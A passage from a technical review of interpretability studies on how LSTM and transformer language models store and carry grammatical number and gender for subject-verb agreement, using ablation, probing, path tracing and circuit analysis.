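An AUC of 0 means that the other units carry substantial information about the number of the wrong noun. The test included only SP and PS sentences, in which the attractor always has the opposite number to the subject, so units that switch to the latest noun make the classifier wrong every time. The test could not detect this switch in SS and PP sentences, where both nouns have the same number. Each short-range unit on its own gives an AUC above 0.9 when the subject appears, which drops to 0 when an attractor replaces it.

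*Under the Hood* describes a similar experiment on the same network with natural sentences. The experimenters trained a separate classifier at each word and tested it at every other word. Classifiers trained at the subject transferred poorly to later words, while those trained at words between the subject and the verb transferred well to the other words in between. The experimenters infer that the network first encodes number in a short-lived form and then in a more stable one. This is compatible with there being two kinds of unit, since the many short-range units probably dominate what a classifier learns at the subject.

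The two studies differ more on why the network makes mistakes. In *Under the Hood*, classifiers did worse on sentences that the network got wrong, even at the subject, before any attractor, which suggests that the network encoded number incorrectly from the start. Lakretz and colleagues instead suspected that the short-range units interfered later. They based this on a qualitative observation of template sentences, so both kinds of error may well occur.

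Only interventions can provide evidence that the network uses the information the classifiers decode. This evidence comes from the ablations of units 776 and 988 and from the small adjustments to the network's state in *Under the Hood*.

### Unit 1150 and the control of the gates

For a number unit to store and release its value at the right words, its gates need a signal that marks where the subject's phrase begins and ends. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure, measured as syntactic depth (the number of phrases still open at each word). In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth climbs from 1 at "Ten" to 6 at "teachers", then falls to 2 at "are".

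Depth tends to increase with position in the sentence, so a unit that counted words could appear to track depth. To prevent this, the team selected 4,033 words from 1,303 sentences so that every combination of positions 7 to 12 and depths 3 to 8 was equally common. They fitted a regression that predicted depth from the outputs of all the units. It explained 85% of the variance in held-out data, and including word frequency made almost no difference. The team called a unit a "syntax unit" if its regression weight lay more than three standard deviations from the mean.

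Regression weights can mislead when units are correlated, so the team also ablated the syntax units together and compared the effect with that of ablating random groups. This test is evidence that the group plays a role in agreement, but it does not show which units in the group matter.

Unit 1150 had one of the highest regression weights and was the only syntax unit with an easily interpretable pattern. Its stored value keeps rising until the main verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes before it.

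This unit's connections fit the role of a controller. The table compares the weights from this unit to the number units' gates with the weights from all the other units in the layer, after scaling each weight by the sending unit's maximum activity.

| Gate receiving the connection | z-score for unit 776 | z-score for unit 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

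Between subject and verb, unit 1150 is positive and pushes the number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, so they keep their stored values and new nouns have little effect on them. When it turns negative at the end of that span, it pushes the gates the other way, and the number units can store the number of a new subject. If each z-score is computed over a gate's 650 incoming weights, the squared scores add up to 650, so a score of −16.2 means this one connection accounts for about 40% of the variance in those weights.

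The evidence that unit 1150 controls the gates is indirect. If the number units depended on 1150 alone, silencing it should have done about as much damage as silencing them, but the single-unit search found no such effect. Other units, or the gates' own constants, probably help control the gates. A more direct test would be to silence 1150 and record whether the input gates of 776 and 988 open at the attractor.

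Unit 1150 also has functions beyond agreement. In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) fed the same network identical passages from *Anna Karenina* after different openings and measured how many words it took for the resulting difference in a unit's activity to halve. It took about seven words for unit 1150 and about three for units 776 and 988, while about 70% of the units they measured took fewer than three. A long-range unit can have a three-word timescale in ordinary text like these passages, because a new subject soon overwrites the old one.

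Chien and colleagues also counted each unit's strong connections to the gates of the other second-layer units, and unit 1150 had the most. Silencing it should therefore disturb many functions. Lakretz and colleagues lacked the resources to look for syntax units in the Italian networks, so the evidence for this part of the mechanism comes only from English.

### Following influence along paths

Lu and colleagues, whose gradient method also picked out units 776 and 988, traced how the subject's number reaches the verb in the English network. They treated the network's gates, candidate values, stored values and outputs at each word as nodes in a graph connecting the subject to the verb scores. They measured how strongly the subject's number affects the difference between the scores of the correct and wrong verb forms, then divided that effect among all the paths through the graph.

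The chain rule of calculus gives each path's share of the total influence. A path's influence is the product of the sensitivities along its steps, and the influences of all paths add up to the total. If one path has sensitivities of 0.5 and 0.8 and the only other path has 0.2 and 0.5, they contribute 0.4 and 0.1, so the first accounts for 80% of the influence.

The same path carried the most positive influence on average in every task. It runs from the subject through the candidate, cell and output of the first layer to the candidate of the second layer. It then passes through the second layer's cells from word to word until the output before the verb. The number thus enters memory once and stays there, as the gate recordings suggest. Units 776 and 988 carry the largest shares of the influence through the second layer's cells.

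This main path carried 10% of the positive influence in nounPP sentences with a singular subject and 5% in those with a plural subject. These shares are large for one of 6,946 paths, since an equal division would give each about 0.014%, but at least 90% of the positive influence went through other paths. The main path is less dominant with plural subjects, where a randomly drawn path carried more influence than the main one about 8% of the time.

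Lu and colleagues say that their method gives a finer and more complete view than ablation or classifiers, and it does add the route and the timing. They find that both units matter for both singular and plural, and they call these the only important units when the verb directly follows the subject. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the drop in accuracy on the easy tasks when Lakretz and colleagues silenced the ten short-range units.

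The two accounts also differ on attractors. According to Lu and colleagues, an attractor takes the same kind of path as the subject to influence the model, and units 776 and 988 are among those that carry most of the attractor's influence. Lakretz and colleagues describe these units as protected from attractors.

This disagreement may be one of degree. An input gate near zero still lets a little through, and Lu and colleagues found that the attractor had less influence than the subject.

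To test the paths, they kept some computations and fixed the others at their average values. The table shows accuracy on nounPP in percent.

| Computations kept | SP | PS | Mean of four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74 | 80 | 87 |
| All except the attractor's main path | 94 | 92 | 93 |
| All except the subject's main path | 36 | 24 | 51 |
| Only the subject's main path | 75 | 69 | 70 |

Cutting the attractor's path improves the network's performance, which is good evidence that attractors cause errors by this route. The network needs the subject's path, since cutting it leaves average accuracy at chance. The evidence that this path is enough is weaker. Lu and colleagues conclude that the main paths alone can maintain performance, but keeping only the subject's path preserves just 20 of the 37 points of accuracy above chance. Baseline accuracy on SP and PS is also 12 or 13 points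 lower than Lakretz and colleagues reported for the same network and sentences, and it is unclear why.

Because the test kept or fixed the candidates of all 650 units in each layer at a given word, it supports the claims about the route and timing of number information, but not the claim that units 776 and 988 carry most of it.

### Two subjects waiting for their verbs

The most demanding test uses the mechanism to predict a failure. If a network has only a few long-range units, and they are already storing one subject's number, it should be unable to store a second reliably. It needs to store two when one long dependency sits inside another, as in "the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids". The network has to retain the number of "son" until "avoids", while also retaining the number of "girl" past "fathers" until "loves".

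Lakretz and colleagues tested the Italian network on this construction and three simpler ones, using 4,096 sentences for each. They also tested 61 Italian-speaking students on the same constructions. The table shows translated examples and the results for the embedded verb, which belongs to the second subject.

| Construction | Example | Predicted accuracy | Italian network | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
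| Short-Successive | the son says that the boy loves | good | almost no errors | few errors |
| Long-Successive | the son says that the friend next to the boy knows | good | almost no errors | few errors |
| Short-Nested | the son that the boy observes avoids | no prediction | many errors, but above chance | more errors |
| Long-Nested | the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | poor | below chance when the two subjects differ in number | just above chance when they differ |

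The network failed on the embedded verb, "loves", as the mechanism predicted. Distance cannot explain the failure, because the network performed better than chance on the main verb, "avoids", which is further from its subject. Nor can the number of nouns, because the Long-Successive sentences contain the same sequence of three nouns and differ by only one word up to the embedded verb. In those sentences, the first subject's verb ("says") comes before the second subject.

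Accuracy below chance means that something pushes the embedded verb towards the wrong number, because losing the number of "girl" would by itself only reduce accuracy to chance. The top unit's recorded activity suggests that the main subject's number is responsible. In nested sentences, unit 815 holds that number throughout the embedded clause, so it still encodes the number of "son" when the network has to choose the form of "loves". In successive sentences, its activity returns to about zero after the first verb, and it then stores the second subject's number.

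When the embedded dependency is short, the short-range units can supply the second number, which would explain why the network stays above chance on Short-Nested.

### People on the same sentences

The students read each sentence one word at a time, at two words per second, and reported violations. A third of the 540 sentences had a verb with the wrong number, and the error rate was the share of these that they missed. When the two subjects differed in number, errors rose more on the embedded verb than on the main verb, as in the network. The difference was significant for both Short-Nested (p = 0.02) and Long-Nested (p = 0.008).

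The researchers also predicted that lengthening the embedded dependency would make this effect much larger. It did in the network, but not significantly in people. People still performed above chance on Long-Nested, but only narrowly (p = 0.028).

That narrow margin is weak evidence that people handle these sentences differently. The students, unlike the network, practised on 40 sentences at the start of each session and received feedback after every answer. They also judged a verb they had already seen, whereas the network had to predict it. A reader who tends to answer "correct" when unsure will miss more than half of the violations by guessing, so 50% is a less certain baseline for people than for the network.

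The similarities also don't prove a shared mechanism. According to one established theory, readers retrieve the subject from memory when they reach the verb and sometimes pick a similar noun by mistake. Lakretz and colleagues note that this theory would also predict more errors on the embedded verb.

### Other explanations for the network's failure

Transformers have no LSTM units, but they fail on some of the same sentences. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of GPT-2 and the English Gulordava LSTM on English versions of the nested constructions. The transformers made almost no errors on the embedded verb of Short-Nested. With three more words, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds", all four fell below chance, but only when the embedded subject was singular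 and the other two nouns were plural. The English LSTM fell below chance in both this condition and the reverse one.

Such different networks may fail in the same way partly because of something they have in common, such as training on text in which long nested dependencies are rare. The Italian team replied to a similar objection that these sentences are rare for people too, and that the network's 80 million words of training text exceed what children hear in their first three years. That makes the comparison with people fairer, but it does not show that the network would still fail after training on many such sentences.

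In both conditions where the English LSTM failed, the embedded subject differs in number from the nouns before and after it. A network that matched the verb to the majority of the nouns that did not yet have a verb would also fail there. It would pass the Italian control, where the first noun already has its verb, "says". Sentences in which the third noun agrees with the embedded subject but not with the main subject can separate the two explanations. In these sentences the majority rule gives the right verb, while a long-range unit that holds the main subject's number would still favour the wrong one.

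Having few number units does not necessarily limit a network to tracking one number at a time. In the small LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues trained on an artificial language with deep nesting, unit 23 alone carried the numbers of three nouns at once. Just before each verb, its output clearly distinguished whether that verb should be singular or plural, while smaller differences in the output preserved the numbers of the other nouns. The encoding broke down when many words separated the nouns and verbs. The failure on Long-Nested therefore follows from having few units only if each unit holds one number at a time, as unit 815 appears to do.

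Ablation could test this explanation directly. If the top number units cause the errors on the embedded verb, ablating them in Long-Nested sentences should raise accuracy on that verb and lower it on the main verb. The experimenter would have to replace the units' outputs with a neutral value and score singular and plural subjects separately, because the Italian networks' bias towards the singular could otherwise hide an improvement or create a false one.

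## Repeating the procedure in other networks

So far, the evidence that a few units are decisive comes mainly from LSTMs tracking number in English and Italian. Sukumaran and colleagues repeated the single-unit search for another grammatical feature in another language. Other researchers have looked for grammatical number in transformers, which do not have to store it in the same way.

### Gender agreement in French LSTMs

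The French test resembles the Italian gender test. In "la robe avec le sac est bleue" ("the dress with the bag is blue"), the feminine adjective agrees with "robe" despite the masculine attractor "sac". Sukumaran and colleagues trained eight LSTMs on French Wikipedia and compared the probabilities of "bleue" and "bleu". They also tested past participles, as in "la robe est tombée" ("the dress fell"), and put up to 11 words between the noun and the word that agrees with it. They ablated each of the 1,300 units individually, but never several together.

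Every network had at least one unit that mattered for gender, and in some constructions ablating a single unit cut performance by more than 40%. The number of such units is less clear. Sukumaran and colleagues report one to five per network in their abstract and two or three in their results, but their table lists one unit in three networks, two units in four networks and three units in one network. The count probably depends on the rule used. In the main network, ten different units pass the z-score cut-off in at least one plotted condition, but the table includes only three of them.

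All 14 units in the table are numbered above 650. If the numbering follows the convention for the Gulordava networks, they are all in the second layer, like the main grammatical-number units in the English and Italian networks. If 14 units were drawn at random from two equal layers, all of them would be in the second layer about once in 16,000 draws.

Without a top-k test, we can't tell whether a network with one listed unit has a backup, or whether ablating two listed units together would bring accuracy to chance in every construction. In the main network, ablating single units brought accuracy close to chance on some long-distance sentences, which resembles the English result for number more than the Italian one.

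Ablation hurt agreement with feminine nouns far more than with masculine ones. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that masculine is the default, which the network stores across many weights, while feminine depends on evidence from the noun. But zero ablation would produce the same asymmetry if the units are active only for feminine nouns, so a neutral replacement value would give a fairer test. The Italian networks showed no default gender, so a masculine default is not inevitable.

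### What changes in a transformer

A transformer does not have to carry the number of "boys" from word to word as an LSTM does, because attention can copy information directly from earlier words. The transformer keeps a separate list of values for each word, which every layer updates. To predict the word after "the boys near the car", an attention head compares a query computed at "car" with a key computed at each word so far, and copies the most information from the words whose keys match best. The plural can therefore stay at "boys" until a head copies it to "car" in one step, so no unit has to hold it at "near".

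The experimenter now has to choose where in the sentence to ablate, as well as what. Silencing a value at "boys" may prevent the model from encoding the number, while silencing it at "car" may prevent the model from using that number.

It is also less obvious what counts as a unit in a transformer. Its layers contain neurons, which each apply a nonlinear function to their input, but the layers communicate through the residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds its output. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) explains that a single coordinate of such a sum need not mean anything, because a series of linear steps can express the same information in different coordinates without changing the model's behaviour. Nonlinear functions that act on each value separately reduce this freedom, so neurons are somewhat better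 candidates for an ablation search.

### Ablating the top 1%

The closest large-scale counterpart to the top-k design is the December 2025 study by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, which used residual-stream coordinates as units and ranked them without ablating them first. For each grammatical phenomenon, they recorded every unit's activation at the end of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, ignored its sign, and computed Welch's t-statistic:

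t = (difference between the two means) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of activations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sentences. Silencing the top 1% of units together caused an average loss of 7.61 points, against 1.68 for random units, but the loss varied widely between models. The table gives each model's loss, with unit counts calculated from the number of layers and the width of the residual stream.

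| Model | Units | Units silenced | Mean loss in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 76,800 | 768 | 4.13 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 86,016 | 860 | 3.92 |
| Falcon3 3B | 67,584 | 675 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4-mini | 98,304 | 983 | 5.54 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 87,040 | 870 | 20.91 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 122,880 | 1,228 | 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 131,072 | 1,310 | 12.72 |

Without Gemma and Mistral, the average loss is 3.9 points. Ablating the selected units in DeepSeek caused a smaller loss than ablating random units did on average across the models.

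Two of an LSTM's 1,300 units are 0.15% of the total, and 1% would be 13 units. In these transformers, 0.15% would be 104 to 202 units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also tried 0.5% and 5%, but even 0.5% is at least 337 units, so they did not test whether ablating a handful would be enough. The counts also treat the same coordinate in two layers as two units, although both belong to one running sum. A layer can therefore partly restore a coordinate silenced in the previous layer.

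Their average loss is much smaller than the 44 points that the English LSTM lost on PS without unit 776, but it covers 67 phenomena, many unrelated to agreement, whereas the 44-point loss comes from a single difficult condition. The ranking also selects units for their response to errors rather than for storing number. A unit could respond to the error in "the boys near the car greets the guy" without ever having held the number of "boys".

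The selected units seem to be related to agreement in general. The sets for subject-verb agreement, determiner-noun agreement ("these boys") and anaphor agreement ("the boys hurt themselves") shared 15% to 23% of their units with one another, but only 6% to 8% with the sets for other phenomena. However, one unit in Gemma appeared in the sets for 52 of the 67 phenomena, so some of the selected units probably have very general functions.

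In May 2026, Hardy and Padó tested directly for such general effects in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* They used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that learn thousands of patterns, called features, and rebuild a layer's values from a few of them at a time. In six transformers, they selected the features that were more active on ungrammatical sentences than grammatical ones and set them to zero. If these features only detect errors, removing them should make ungrammatical sentences more probable and not change the probability of grammatical ones.

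For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, removing 15 features raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26, but also of grammatical sentences by 0.23. Nearly 90% of the effect was common to both kinds of sentence. Removing random features lowered both log-likelihoods by about 0.02. Across 13 groups of phenomena and six models, only one case met all of Hardy and Padó's criteria for a specific effect with statistical significance.

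Accuracy on sentence pairs cannot reveal a shared effect like this. Results like those of Kryvosheieva and colleagues would be easier to interpret if they included how ablation changes the probability of the grammatical sentences.

### Where transformers hold number

Ablation can still be highly effective when it targets a circuit for number. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023), ablating such a circuit destroyed a transformer's ability to make verbs agree. Ablating an agreement circuit in a single attention block of GPT-2 small left the model predicting the same kinds of words, but fewer of them matched the subject's number.

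*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) traces the route in more detail in Gemma 2B. One attention head, about three-quarters of the way through the network, writes the subject's number at the last position before the verb, and neurons in the same layer and later ones read it. The most influential neuron takes positive values for plural subjects and negative values for singular ones, much like the bi-polar unit 815 in the Italian LSTM. The head's signal lies along one direction, a fixed weighted combination of many values. Adding or subtracting the direction found with English sentences switched the number of Gemma's Spanish verbs too.

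Solinsky and Pakhomov used sparse autoencoders to look for number at the subject itself in Pythia-70M, a six-layer transformer. Nearly all the relevant features they found were active for plural nouns, and very few were active for singular ones. They conclude that the model represents the plural with a signal and the singular by the absence of that signal, which resembles the singular default in LSTMs. The two-sided neuron in Gemma is compatible with this because it reads the signal at a later stage.

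They tested each feature by swapping its values between the singular and plural versions of a sentence and measuring how far the model's verb preference moved towards the other version's. The table shows the results for the strongest word-embedding feature in each model, on sentences with a prepositional phrase.

| Model | Plural sentence moved towards singular, % | Singular sentence moved towards plural, % |
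|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 63 | 26 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 47 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 33 | 67 |

Removing plural features had more effect than adding them in Pythia and Gemma, but less effect in Llama. The presence of plural features is therefore not enough to predict how much removing them will affect a model.

In the study's larger models, preselecting features by gradients, which estimate the effect of a very small change, missed important features that an exhaustive search later found. One feature strongly promoted plural verbs when the experimenters forced it on, yet Pythia did not use it for long-distance agreement across the relative clauses they tested. Forcing a unit on shows only what it can do, so experimenters test whether the network depends on it by removing it during normal processing.

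A single direction can control agreement even if no single unit does. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) found one direction that controls agreement in each of six language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The measure was again the AUC, here calculated from how strongly the model preferred plural verbs. Keeping only this direction in a late layer left the AUC at 0.91 or higher, removing it lowered the AUC to 0.25 or less, and reversing it lowered the AUC to 0.10 or less.

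A fixed singular default cannot explain an AUC below 0.5, since it would shift the scores of all sentences equally and leave their order unchanged. Something else in the layer must therefore have pushed the verb towards the wrong number after the removal. Attractors or components that normally oppose agreement could do this.

### How the circuit changes during training

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and ten versions of the smaller Pythia-410M with different random seeds. They used a top-k design on neurons. Pythia-1B has 131,072 of them, so they ranked neurons by activation times gradient instead of ablating each one, then tested the top k together in two ways:

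necessity = (G − G_mean) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swap) / (G − G_other)

G is the average log-probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. G_mean is the value of G after the selected values are replaced with their averages, and G_swap is its value after they are replaced with those from the version of the sentence whose subject has the other number. G_other is the value of G when the model reads that other version.

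The models learned agreement within the first 2% of training, but the circuit kept changing. At the subject, the number of neurons needed for 50% necessity and sufficiency generally fell, though unevenly. In Pythia-1B it was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. The attention heads that carried grammatical number to the verb also changed, and no model had the same top three heads at step 2,000 as at the end of training. Lakretz and colleagues ablated units in fully trained LSTMs, so we don't know whether units 776 and 988 took on their roles early in training. Repeating the single-unit search on saved checkpoints would show whether they did.

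In the fully trained Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues narrowed the main route for number agreement to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject detect plurals, the head carries the number to the last position, and eight neurons there influence the verb, some of them working against agreement. The 18 neurons are 0.014% of the model's total, about a tenth of the share that two units make up in an LSTM.

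However, the two figures use different standards. Replacing this circuit with its averages reduces G from 3.48 to 0.76, which gives a necessity of 78%. At a difference of 0.76, the correct verb is still about twice as probable as the wrong one, whereas the LSTM experimenters looked for accuracy at chance. The attention head alone accounts for a necessity of 67%, so most of the effect does not depend on ablating the neurons. Yao and colleagues also chose some of the neurons by hand and do not present the circuit as the complete mechanism.

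The circuit works about as well on relative clauses and natural sentences as on the original template, but it fails when an adverb follows the attractor. In the English LSTM, units 776 and 988 remain important in such sentences.

Longer training can spread a computation over more dimensions. As Schiffman trained small transformers to add numbers in modular arithmetic, the number of dimensions needed to preserve performance stayed stable, but the number that had to be removed to destroy it grew. The training used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favoured spreading the computation over many equivalent copies. The k at which ablation reduces accuracy to chance may therefore depend on how long a network trained and with what penalty, even if its accuracy before ablation no longer changes.

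### Newer recurrent models

No published study appears to have ablated individual units in Mamba, RWKV or xLSTM, three newer families of recurrent models, to test agreement. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, showed that Mamba's recurrent state keeps earlier content readable. In one test, they gave the models lists of 80 words and recovered earlier words from the state at later positions. An agreement test would have to establish which values in the state hold the subject's number and whether the model needs them to choose the verb.

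### Does gating favour single units?

Lakretz and colleagues speculate that LSTMs store number in single units because of their gates. Each gate acts directly on one unit's stored value and affects other units only indirectly, so a simple feature may be easier to control if it has a unit to itself. They note that networks with other kinds of units might develop a different mechanism.

To see why the idea is plausible, suppose that two cells hold 0.9 and 0.3, and that the network encodes the subject's number in their sum (1.2) and some other feature in their difference (0.6). The network must now keep the number and clear the other feature. Equal forget gates would shrink the sum and the difference by the same factor. Closing only the second cell's gate would increase the difference to 0.9. Gates of 1/3 and 1 would clear the difference, but they would also halve the sum, and other stored values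 would require other gates. If each feature has its own cell, the network can set one forget gate to 1 and the other to 0.

This argument explains why number should align with individual units, but it explains less well why so few units store it. Ten units could each store the number separately, as long as their gates opened and closed together. Short-range number is spread over at least ten units in the English network, and Lakretz and colleagues found ten more number units in the released Italian one. All of these units have the same kind of gates as the long-range units. Perhaps long-range units are rarer because each needs precisely timed gates, which take more training to learn.

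LSTM gates also seem unnecessary for sparse storage, since Pythia-1B has none and still developed neurons that detect plurals. Any function that acts on each value separately may make a network more likely to store a feature in its own unit. The LSTM trained on an artificial language with deep nesting also developed a sparse mechanism, so the rarity of deeply nested sentences in ordinary text seems unlikely to explain the sparsity in LSTMs.

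Testing the conjecture would require training several kinds of network on the same text, with the same number of units and many random seeds. These could be a standard LSTM, an LSTM in which groups of ten cells share their gates, and a simple recurrent network without gates. (The original LSTM of 1997 already allowed several cells to share gates.) If the conjecture is right, ablating the best single unit should do less damage in the shared-gate network than in the standard one, while ablating a whole group should still do a lot of damage.

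The experimenter could also compare ablating the best single unit with ablating the best single direction in each network. If the two ablations do similar damage, number lines up with a unit. If removing the direction does much more damage, number is spread across units, even if a single direction describes it well. The networks would have to be about equally accurate on SP and PS before ablation, which may be difficult without gates. A network that never learned to hold number past an attractor would have no long-range units, so ablating its units would not show how it would have stored number.

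The two versions of Mamba allow a related comparison. Values in the first version's state can decay at different rates, while large groups of values in Mamba-2's state share one rate. If the conjecture is correct, single values should matter more in the first version. But the released models also differ in other ways, so a convincing test would again require training matched networks from scratch.
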